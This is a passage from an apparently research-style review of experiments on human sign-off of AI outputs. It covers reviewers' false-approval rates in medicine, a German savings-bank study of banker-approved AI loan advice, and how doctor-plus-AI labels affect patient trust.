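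Other experiments point the same way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with a prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones (a loss of sensitivity, in signal detection terms). SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. However, the differences among the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers toned down their conclusions in a revised version.

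### Adding a human to an automated decision

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) compared automated decisions with and without a person who could change them. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at a technical university, to predict how well American teenagers had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each teenager. Participants chose between the estimates of a statistical model and those of another person, knowing that the two were about equally accurate. The chosen estimate became the final prediction, but one of the two groups could adjust it first.

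The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in the predictions they submitted, but the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. People changed 63% of the estimates they received, so rubber-stamping didn't cause the increase. Bankers in another experiment also changed an AI's advice without improving it.

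The human check did less to correct the worst estimates than the others, although its main purpose is to catch the worst errors. People adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates, compared with 64% of the rest, and their adjustments to the least accurate ones were smaller.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the participants had the same nine facts as the model. A very wrong estimate usually meant that a teenager had scored unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, which nothing in the profile would have revealed. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the person's information overlapped completely with the machine's. A doctor who checks a draft only against the notes the model was given is in much the same position, though his training may let him see more in them.

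Sele and Chugunova's participants were not experts and received no feedback, so the loss of accuracy may not generalise, but the gain in acceptance may well do so. Half of the participants gave a score above 85 out of 100 when asked whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Adding a sign-off could therefore increase a clinic's use of its model, and confidence in it, without reducing errors.

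### When reviewers catch errors

Reviewers stop some errors, and sometimes most of them. The AI misclassified all of the last ten heart sounds, and the physicians overruled it 58% of the time, although they had read that it was 96% accurate and few of them realised that it was failing.

Experience can help physicians resist an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced got 45.5% right, so even the most experienced were wrong more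 than half the time. In the heart-sound study, experience made no detectable difference, but that sample included few experienced doctors.

Reviewers also do better when they have something specific to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the innovation competition, found that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's rejections on objective criteria overrode more of them. Evaluators can compare an objective claim with the proposal, but they have little to look up when they review a judgment of how promising an idea is.

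An explanation can supply that kind of information if it exposes a fault. In a lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people overrode an AI's recommendations more often when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. They were objecting to how the AI reached its recommendations, since these were still the profitable ones. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. The clinic's doctor might also leave the kidney results unopened, because he has forty drafts to clear before lunch.

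A warning that the AI could err is easy to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who had received such a warning later reported spotting errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But people who report spotting errors haven't necessarily corrected them.

The evidence here that more time, training or feedback helps is disappointing. The physicians could replay every heart sound and still approved 42% of the wrong answers in the last block. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who were trained in AI and free to ignore a chatbot's advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% when the advice contained errors in three of six cases and 84.9% when it contained none. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians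 struggle to learn from patient outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions. Its participants did not know whether the AI had been validated and probably assumed it had. Feedback may work better if reviewers already have reason to think that the AI could be wrong.

Making reviewers more willing to overrule the AI would not solve the problem either, because they also reject correct answers. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but with its help their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease that is less obvious on a scan, and these errors persisted despite the AI's correct diagnosis.

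### Realistic false-approval rates

These experiments allow a rough estimate of how many wrong outputs get past a reviewer. In another study, from Wharton, people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time (reported in Constantin, 2026).

| Reviewers | Conditions | Wrong outputs that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and final-year students (Schlicker and colleagues) | Saw the AI's answer first | 35% |
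| Physicians and final-year students (Schlicker and colleagues) | Judged first | 48% |
| Most experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Saw a suggested rating | Up to 55% |
| Least experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Saw a suggested rating | Up to 80% |
| Participants in Cohen and Kraus's experiments (SmarterArticles) | Saw the AI's estimated chance of being right | 63% |
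| Participants in Cohen and Kraus's experiments (SmarterArticles) | Read the AI's explanation | 84% |
| Participants in the Wharton study (Constantin) | Saw the AI's answer | 80% |

The radiologists' figures are upper limits because the rating scale has several categories, so a wrong rating was not always the one the AI had suggested. The tasks are too different for an average to be meaningful. Even so, every figure is far above the 10% that the clinic's patient assumed, and the lax reviewer's 80% no longer seems exaggerated.

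The heart-sound study allows a rough estimate of how much an approval should raise confidence in an AI's output. In the first block, participants must have approved between 79% and 90% of the AI's right answers. With a false-approval rate of 42%, an approval roughly doubles the odds that an output is right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a sign-off would raise the probability to about 95%, compared with the 98.8% that the patient expected. The estimate is rough because it combines rates from two different blocks, and a real reviewer facing rarer and subtler errors might do worse.

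The same reviewer's false-approval rate can also change. In these experiments, people's success at correcting errors varied with whether the mistake was harsh or lenient, and perhaps with how the AI presented its answer. A clinic that has measured its doctors' false-approval rate on one model's recommendations alone should measure it again when the vendor adds fluent explanations.

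## Bank customers given AI advice approved by a banker

If reviewers let through a third or more of an AI's errors, it matters how much their approval sways the people who receive the output. The most realistic evidence comes from a study at a large German savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave the bank's customers advice on whether to invest in personal loans, and compared how closely the customers followed it when it came from an AI alone and when a banker had the final say.

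### How the bankers changed the advice

The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans from a lending platform. It used seven facts about a loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default. Its predictions were right 73% of the time on loans that were not in its training data. It then put the loan in one of seven risk classes and recommended investing if the expected payoff was better than keeping the money.

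Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24, both before and after seeing the AI's risk class for each loan. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so the bankers would have to form their own, and paid them for accuracy. The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's about 58% of the time before they saw its risk class and 70% afterwards, so they took the AI into account without copying it.

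The bankers' changes did not make the advice detectably better or worse. The final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. Non-experts in Sele and Chugunova's study made a model's predictions slightly worse, and it is disappointing that paid professionals didn't clearly improve on the AI either.

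Bankers changed many of the AI's recommendations, though the net effect on accuracy was small. Each recommendation was a yes or a no, so every disagreement either corrected the AI or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The bankers disagreed with the AI on 30 recommendations in 100 and ended up 3 points less accurate than it, so they must have corrected about 13 errors and introduced about 16. If the AI was right 73% of the time on these loans too, it was right about 81% of the time when the banker agreed with it, and the banker was right about 45% of the time when they disagreed. Customers were told only that a banker was involved, and would have learned more from hearing whether the banker agreed with the AI.

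### Customers followed the banker more

In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 visitors to two of the bank's branches. The analysis leaves out seven who gave the same answers for every loan. The other 130 had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They decided, received advice and decided again. At least one participant in ten would be paid the real outcome of one randomly chosen decision.

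The researchers randomly varied how they described the adviser. They told 45 customers that it was an AI, and 42 that it was a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had the final say. The other 43 received the same advice as those 42 but were told only about the bank manager. For each loan, this advice was the verdict most of the bankers had reached, presented as coming from one person.

Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had approved it than when it came from the AI alone. Given the margin of error, the difference could be from about 6 to 25 points.

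That estimate comes from only four of the ten loans, and on all four the advice turned out to be right. On the other six, the AI's advice and the bankers' advice differed in the risk class, the recommendation or both. Yang and colleagues' regression gives each version of the advice its own baseline, which is a sensible way to separate the effect of the banker's name from the effect of different advice. But only one of the two groups saw each version on those six loans, so those loans can't contribute to the estimate.

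| Four loans with identical advice | Decisions matching the advice before customers saw it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser described as an AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Adviser described as a banker with an AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

The AI's advice had no net effect on these loans when it came without a banker, but the same advice from a banker changed about one decision in seven. This is good evidence that a sign-off can reduce under-reliance, but the field experiment can't show whether it also makes people follow wrong advice.

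The effect was larger for riskier loans (21.3 points) than for safer ones (9.4 points, not significantly different from zero). Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that uncertain customers rely more on the banker's presence than on the content of the advice. However, each figure is based on only two loans, and the margins of error overlap. The advice was also to decline both riskier loans and invest in both safer ones, so customers may have paid more attention to the banker because he or she urged caution.

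Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference. Customers who knew about the AI followed the advice about 5 points less than those who thought it came from a banker alone. Given the margin of error, mentioning the AI could have made customers follow the advice at most 2 points more. So the banker's involvement seems to have been enough to persuade customers, without any added appeal from the AI.

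Both descriptions of a banker also assured customers that the banker's commission gave him or her no incentive to mislead them. The description of the AI didn't include a similar assurance, although a customer might reasonably wonder whose interests a bank's AI serves. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore reflect what customers read about the banker's pay.

### How much the customers gained

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 45% higher with the banker than with the AI alone. That figure depends heavily on their measure, the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives losing everything far more weight than any gain. On this scale, keeping €100 instead of losing it counts for 4.6, while doubling it to €200 counts for only 0.7.

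The gain came from the risky loans, where the estimated effect was 0.79. Because both comparable risky loans defaulted, an effect of this size would result if about 17 more customers in every 100 had turned them down. Each of those customers saved €100, so the average gain was about €17 per loan. The two safer loans showed no detectable gain. Averaged over all four loans, the banker's involvement was worth about €9 per €100 loan, which is roughly a tenth of what customers with the AI alone would have received and much less than 45%.

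The result also depends on which loans are counted. Across all ten loans and all three groups, the average payoff was €115 on customers' first decisions and €111 after advice. Based on the loans' interest rates and outcomes, a customer would have received about €111 per loan by always following the bankers, about €107 by always following the AI, and about €112 by investing in all ten loans without reading anything.

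This looks odd because the AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans, but some of their mistakes were expensive. Both advised against a five-year loan at 18.25% interest, which the borrower repaid. Anyone who took that advice missed a profit of €131, more than they would have lost on a default. One more default among the high-interest loans would have reversed the comparison, so ten loans are too few to tell whether the advice was worth following in general. Customers in the banker group did gain by following good advice that they would otherwise have used too little, but only on the four loans where one can compare the groups.

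### Why a banker's approval persuades

In 2024 Yang and colleagues ran an online follow-up with 100 German speakers and included 87 in the analysis. The follow-up fixed several problems with the field experiment. Everyone received the bankers' advice on all ten loans, whether the description attributed it to an AI or to a banker who had used one. The two descriptions were about equally long and no longer mentioned commissions. Both stated that the adviser was right in about 70% of cases.

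The banker's name still increased alignment with the advice, but only by 7.1 points, less than half the effect at the bank. The uncertainty range is about 1 to 13 points, and Yang and colleagues note that the two effects do not differ significantly. The smaller figure is still probably the better estimate of the name's own effect, because it comes from the cleaner comparison.

Participants expected a banker to make the AI's advice more accurate, but this explains little of the effect of the banker's name. Before hearing the 70% figure, they guessed on average that the AI would be right 69% of the time, a banker 65% and a banker with an AI 76%. These guesses did not predict who followed the advice, and allowing for them left the effect almost unchanged. The guess for a banker alone is also hard to reconcile with the field experiment, where customers followed a banker at least as readily as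 a banker with an AI.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker works mainly as a peripheral cue, making people feel better about relying on the advice. They call this feeling emotional trust, and measured it by asking participants how comfortable and content they felt relying on the adviser. Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, which accounted for about 4 points of extra alignment. There was no such effect among people who had been more certain.

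The evidence for emotional trust as the cause is weaker than the evidence against expected accuracy. Controlling for emotional trust reduced the effect of the banker's name only from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of it unexplained. Participants rated their trust at the end of the study, by which time following the advice could have made them more comfortable with it. Of five possible explanations tested in a sample of 87 people, only emotional trust had a significant link with uncertainty. People may also feel comfortable relying on a banker because they think she is likely to be right. Yang and colleagues did not ask what participants believed about accuracy after reading the 70% figure, so some may have expected the banker to be more accurate than that.

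### The same pull with good and bad advice

If people follow a banker for reasons unrelated to accuracy, they will follow her bad advice too. A short calculation shows when this does harm.

Suppose that customers judge 60% of loans correctly on their own and that their errors are independent of the adviser's. If the advice is right 70% of the time, they will disagree with it on 46 loans in 100. The advice will be right on 28 of these and the customer on 18. Now suppose that a banker's name leads customers to give way on 15.5 more of these disagreements, chosen at random. They will gain about 9.4 right decisions and lose about 6.1, so they will be right about 3.4 more times in 100. The same calculation works for better and worse advice:

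| Advice is right | Disagreements per 100 loans | Advice right in those disagreements | Change in right decisions from following 15.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 42 | 36 | +11.1 |
| 70% | 46 | 28 | +3.4 |
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | −3.1 |
| 30% | 54 | 12 | −8.6 |

Following the advice helps a customer only if it is more accurate than her own judgment. A sign-off can therefore do harm even when the advice is right more often than not, and harm is more likely when the customer's own judgment is good. Yang and colleagues caution against applying their results where an AI is unreliable, because customers might then do better to discount its advice.

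Their online experiment suggests that the danger is real. Everyone in it saw the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The bankers had rated six of the ten loans as more than moderately risky, and their advice was right on only three of those. The banker's name had its clearest effect on these six loans, raising alignment by 8.9 points. On the other four, where the advice was always right, it raised alignment by 3.7 points, which is not significantly different from zero. If this extra reliance was spread evenly within each set, then with €100 at stake on each loan it would have lost people about €7 in total on the six risky loans and gained them about €7 on the other four, leaving them no better off.

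In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested both good and bad advice. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one better than the other in every respect. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively than the chatbot did.

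So a human adviser isn't always more persuasive than a machine. This chatbot could present arguments in conversation, whereas the AI at the savings bank gave only a risk class and a recommendation. A human sign-off may make less difference when the AI is already persuasive.

### Studies in which human review added nothing

Two other studies from 2026 found that people did not rely more on advice from a human and an AI together. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, used the judge-advisor method to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more.

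The other study, *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), was about investment research. In one experiment, participants read identical reports attributed to a human, an opaque AI, a transparent AI, or an AI under human supervision. The attribution had only small effects on how credible they found the report and none on how they invested. They found the report least credible when it was attributed to the AI under human supervision. Another experiment tested five possible reasons why a source affects credibility. The most important was whether people inferred that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it".

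Cillo and colleagues' result is closer to Yang and colleagues' than it first appears, because in both studies people expected a human and an AI together to be more accurate, but that expectation did not lead them to follow the advice more. The results differ on whether a human's involvement persuades people for some other reason.

Differences in how the studies described the human may explain much of this. The bank's customers read that a manager at their own bank had combined his or her expertise with the AI's information, was free to overrule it, made the final decision and had no reason to mislead them. By contrast, a label such as "human-supervised AI" leaves readers to guess what the supervision involved, and may even suggest that the AI needs watching. The effect was less than half as large online, where the banker was a stranger and the text did not mention pay. This fits the idea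 that people respond to evidence of a proper review rather than the mere presence of a human, but nobody has tested it by varying the description within one experiment.

If that is right, some of what Yang and colleagues call emotional trust may be a belief, which they did not ask about, that the banker had checked the advice properly. Such a belief would be a reasonable basis for following the advice if it were well founded. It was only half true at the bank, where the bankers did review the loans and overrule the AI, but the advice was no more accurate afterwards. Customers could hardly guess that from even an honest description of the procedure.

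The type of task might matter as well. According to *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people prefer combined advice when they choose between sources or rate them, but this pattern often changes when they receive advice unasked and revise an earlier judgment. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues saw this change in two preregistered studies, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. Participants gave combined advice no more weight than an algorithm's, and they discounted identical advice less when they believed that it came at least partly from an algorithm. The type of task may help explain Cillo and colleagues' result, but not why it differs from the result at the savings bank, where customers were also revising earlier decisions after unsolicited advice.

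In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 American adults judged advice on eight financial decisions. The researchers varied the advice's style and source label independently while keeping the recommendation the same. Style influenced people's judgments of the message and its safety more than the label did, and people liked advice in an expert's style best even when it had no label. An AI that writes like an expert may therefore gain much of the benefit of an expert's name before any expert has read its output.

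### Telling people how accurate the advice is

A bank could help customers rely on good advice and not on bad by stating how often its advice is right. Cillo and colleagues found that stating accuracy made people use advice from every kind of source more, and that they used the more accurate sources more often, whether human, algorithmic or combined. Stated accuracy is a better basis for reliance than a name because the figure can fall when the advice gets worse.

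The number has to measure the right thing, though. Customers at the savings bank whose description mentioned the AI read that it had identified 70% of the borrowers who went on to default. That figure doesn't show how accurate the AI was, because an AI that flagged every borrower would identify 100% of the defaulters and be useless. Customers who read that a banker had worked with the AI saw the same 70%, which described the AI alone, so they couldn't tell whether the banker had improved on it. The patient in the clinic would have the same problem if she read how often the model is right but not how often the approved replies are.

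People may rely too little on good advice even when they are told how accurate the adviser is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions on their own and got 37% right. They then saw the answers of an AI they had been told was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose only to about 50%, and explanations of the AI's answers did not raise it further. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as usual, they could have done far better by always adopting its answers. They may not have realised how often they were wrong, and it is hard to use a figure for an adviser's accuracy without some idea of your own.

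## Patients told that a doctor and an AI were both involved

Customers followed an AI's advice more closely when it carried a banker's name than when it carried the AI's, but adding a doctor's name to a chatbot's advice does not always have the same effect. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. All participants read the same replies, but a third were told that the replies came from a doctor, a third that they came from an AI-supported chatbot, and a third that both were involved.

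The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. They rated replies as more reliable when the replies were labeled as coming from a doctor than from the chatbot (d = 0.28) or from both (d = 0.29). The gaps in perceived empathy were almost the same (0.27 and 0.26), and the label made no difference to how easy people found the replies to understand. These effects are small. With a d of 0.28, a random person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the chatbot group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

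Reliability and empathy ratings were no higher with the joint label than with the chatbot label. With 350 people in each group, the results are consistent with the doctor's involvement raising reliability ratings by at most about 0.14 standard deviations.

The second study, of 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern. Participants also said they were less willing to follow the advice under either AI label than under the doctor's (d of at least 0.31). At the end, they could save a link to the platform, which was fictitious. In the doctor group, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of the chatbot group and 22.9% of the joint group, and neither AI group differed significantly from the doctor group. So the groups that said they were less willing to follow the advice were about as interested in the service. But saving a link takes little effort,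 and a curious person might do it without ever following the service's advice.

The joint label would have been accurate for every participant, because Reis and colleagues generated all the replies with ChatGPT 3.5 and a physician then edited them, added information and checked their accuracy. The people who gave the highest ratings thought a doctor had written these replies.

### "Used AI" and "checked the AI"

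The joint label read "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". This describes a real review, in which the doctor changed the text, but it names the chatbot first and has the doctor working on its draft. The savings bank's description put the manager in charge. Readers may take the chatbot label to mean a machine's answer that needed correcting, and the bank's description to mean a professional's decision made with a tool. Reis and colleagues tested only one wording, but they cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a human and an AI together more when assured that humans would make the final decision.

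The order of work matters to people. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey that asked 524 American adults which way of reaching a difficult diagnosis they would trust most. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor working alone, and 26.7% chose a doctor who made the diagnosis and then consulted an AI. Only 7.8% chose an AI that made the diagnosis and a doctor who checked it, which is how the clinic with the ibuprofen reply works.

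In the focus groups of *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, many patients wanted the doctor to assess the case independently, not merely check that the AI's output was plausible.

### When the doctor sees the AI's answer

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested how the order in which the doctor and AI worked and the kind of help the AI gave affect patient trust. In two vignette experiments, participants imagined themselves in written scenarios about four visits to an eye doctor, who always made the final diagnosis. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in retinal images (descriptive support), while in others it also suggested a diagnosis (diagnostic support).

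In the first experiment, 489 people in Germany rated their trust in the doctor's decisions on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 5.28 with no AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. The score for diagnostic support was significantly lower than the other two. Willingness to follow the advice differed less (5.55, 5.62 and 5.42), and not significantly. In their comments, participants worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and some asked that the doctor commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

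The second experiment, with 570 people, tested that idea.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Viewed the scans and the AI's highlights together | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Assessed the scans, then viewed the AI's highlights | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Viewed the scans and the AI's diagnosis together | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Assessed the scans, then viewed the AI's diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

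When the doctor judged first, trust in decisions made with a diagnostic AI rose by about half a point, to roughly the level of the other groups. The order made no difference when the AI only highlighted features. With a diagnostic AI, willingness to follow the advice rose by 0.29 of a point when the doctor judged first, but this change was not significant. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every scenario ended with a worrying result that called for treatment, so people may have wanted to follow the advice to be safe, regardless of how the doctor reached it. Ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. The participants averaged about 25 years old, while two of the four scenarios involved eye diseases that are more common in later life.

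Patients have more confidence in doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's output than the evidence supports. Some experiments found that judging first reduces over-reliance on the AI, but it didn't help in the heart-sound study. A clinic could adopt this procedure, tell its patients and gain their trust without catching any more errors.

### Does a doctor's endorsement raise trust in the AI?

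In an experiment on skin-cancer apps, patients did trust results more when a dermatologist was involved. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) asked 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel to imagine using an app to check a mole. Each person saw a high-risk and a low-risk result from an AI alone, and the same two results from an AI with a dermatologist. Trust in the result averaged 76.9 out of 100 with the dermatologist and 65.7 without.

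Their intentions changed as well. After a high-risk result, the share who would make an appointment with their GP the same day rose from 58% with the AI alone to 66% with the dermatologist also involved. After a low-risk result, the share who would leave the mole alone unless it changed rose from 45% to 57%. This reassurance spares GPs some unnecessary visits when the mole is harmless, but it delays treatment when both the AI and the dermatologist have missed a melanoma.

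Swain and colleagues suggest that they found a benefit where the chatbot experiments did not because their participants had a clearer idea of what the AI was for. Another likely reason is that each participant saw both versions, which invites comparison. Respondents could also compare options in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026) that asked 1,010 patients in Europe and the United States about three ways of writing documents on clinical trials. 12.3% would have "a lot" of trust in documents written by AI alone, compared with 33.4% if a human reviewed them and 39.1% if humans wrote them without AI. A patient who receives one approved reply has nothing to compare it with, so she is more like the people who read the chatbot's replies under a single label. But the bank's customers also read only one description, and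 the banker's name still swayed them, so comparison can't be the whole explanation.

All this concerns trust in outputs that a human has reviewed, not trust in the system, which Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, define as willingness to adopt an AI and keep using it. The evidence that a doctor's endorsement raises trust in the system comes mostly from interviews. In a review of 40 studies, Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, found three in which patients were more likely to trust an AI that their clinical team endorsed. Interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* suggest that good experiences with doctors and hospitals also raise patients' trust in the AI that those doctors and hospitals use. However, *Patients'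 and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* concludes that patients trust the human expert and not the system.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence, from an experiment in which 340 American patients chose between pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. A label stating that medical experts endorsed the device made patients 7.3 percentage points more likely to trust it over the alternative. A label stating that the patient's own healthcare provider had verified the device's results raised that likelihood by 15.5 points, about twice as much, and by 23.4 points among people aged 55 or over.

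This looks like trust transfer, since people were asked which device they trusted more. But they may have assumed their doctor would keep checking the device's results. None of these studies tested whether trust lasts after the doctor stops checking.

Yoo and colleagues showed 18 heart patients prototype fact sheets about two medical AI tools. Patients found a clinician's recommendation reassuring, and some seemed to stop considering a tool's other features once they saw that a regulator had approved it.

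### Does using AI lower trust in the doctor?

Patients may trust a doctor less when they are told that she uses AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. When the advertisement mentioned that the doctor used AI, people rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66, depending on what the AI was for. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15 when the doctor used AI for treatment, and to 3.32 even when it only helped with administration.

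Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the penalty again when they asked 1,030 American adults a larger set of questions in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*. When an advertisement said the doctor used AI for diagnosis and treatment, people were less inclined to follow the doctor's treatment plan and more inclined to seek a second opinion than when it said the doctor never used AI. They would also pay less, travel less far and wait less time for an appointment. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary disclosure, because advertising that a doctor never uses AI makes its absence a selling point. In an exploratory analysis, the penalty was larger among people under 45, so it may not fade as a generation more familiar with AI grows older.

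An advertisement contains very little other information about a doctor, so any mention of AI carries more weight than it would in a consultation. Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, 2024) gave 398 Dutch patients a fuller scenario, about either a newborn with a possible infection or an adult with arthritis. Overall, the physician's use of AI had no significant effect on trust in the physician. In the newborn scenario, though, women rated a physician who used AI lower for competence and integrity.

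People may mind a doctor's use of AI less when they know the doctor. In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up with new technology. They might react differently in practice, but the experiments that found a penalty all involved doctors whom participants had never met. Schaffernak and colleagues chose unfamiliar doctors on purpose. They found that people considered a doctor who used AI less trustworthy than one who didn't only when the doctor viewed the scans and the AI's diagnosis together.

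A clinic could avoid the penalty by not disclosing that it uses AI, but patients would probably object if they found out. In a survey by Edwards and colleagues, 93% thought it at least somewhat important for organisations to disclose how they had used AI in documents for patients.

### Whether the trust is deserved

Most of these experiments kept the advice the same and changed only what people read about its source, so they can measure how much people trust a sign-off but not whether it deserves that trust. Reis and colleagues describe their 2024 results as a bias against AI, and the replies were indeed equally good under every label, though readers had no way of knowing that.

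Suppose a doctor who answers patients without AI is right 95% of the time. Patients would be wrong to trust him more than the replies approved by the clinic's strict reviewer (97.7% right), but justified in trusting him more than those approved by the lax one (91.7%). If a reply is labeled only as a chatbot's answer revised by a doctor, patients can't tell which reviewer approved it.

People do respond to the quality of an AI when they know how good it is. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits to have a rash examined. Every visit involved an AI's diagnosis.

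| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clinician present, rather than absent | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |

In the smartwatch experiment by Zhu and colleagues, stated accuracy also mattered about as much as a provider's verification (16.6 points versus 15.5). So patients don't treat a doctor's involvement as a substitute for performance if they have information about both.

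But real patients seldom have a figure for the AI's performance, though they can easily see that a clinician is involved. A company whose AI is worse than a general practitioner could attract about as many patients by adding a clinician as by improving the AI to a general practitioner's standard, even if the clinician caught no errors. If patients valued the clinician as a safeguard, they should care more about having one when the AI makes more errors. The figures from Bracic and colleagues are averages over AIs of every quality, so they don't show whether patients reason this way.

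## Readers judging bad arguments under human and AI labels

A label can raise or lower readers' trust in everything that carries it, or it can change how well they tell good content from bad. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues call the first effect "deception bias" and the second "truth discrimination". Calibrated reliance depends on truth discrimination, which an experiment can measure only if some of its content is bad.

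Suppose readers rate good answers 4 out of 5 and bad ones 2. One label raises both ratings by half a point, so readers trust everything a little more but still see the difference. Another leaves good answers at 4 but raises bad ones to 3.5. An experiment that used only good answers would show no effect from the second label, although it is much more dangerous because readers rate bad answers almost as highly as good ones.

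Many label studies, including the one by Reis and colleagues on medical advice, don't vary the accuracy of the content. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A notice that ChatGPT had generated it lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, but whether this made readers better judges depends on how accurate the article was. Using only bad content doesn't solve the problem. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) criticises an earlier study of image labels because all its images were AI-generated and misleading, so it couldn't show how labels affect harmless posts.

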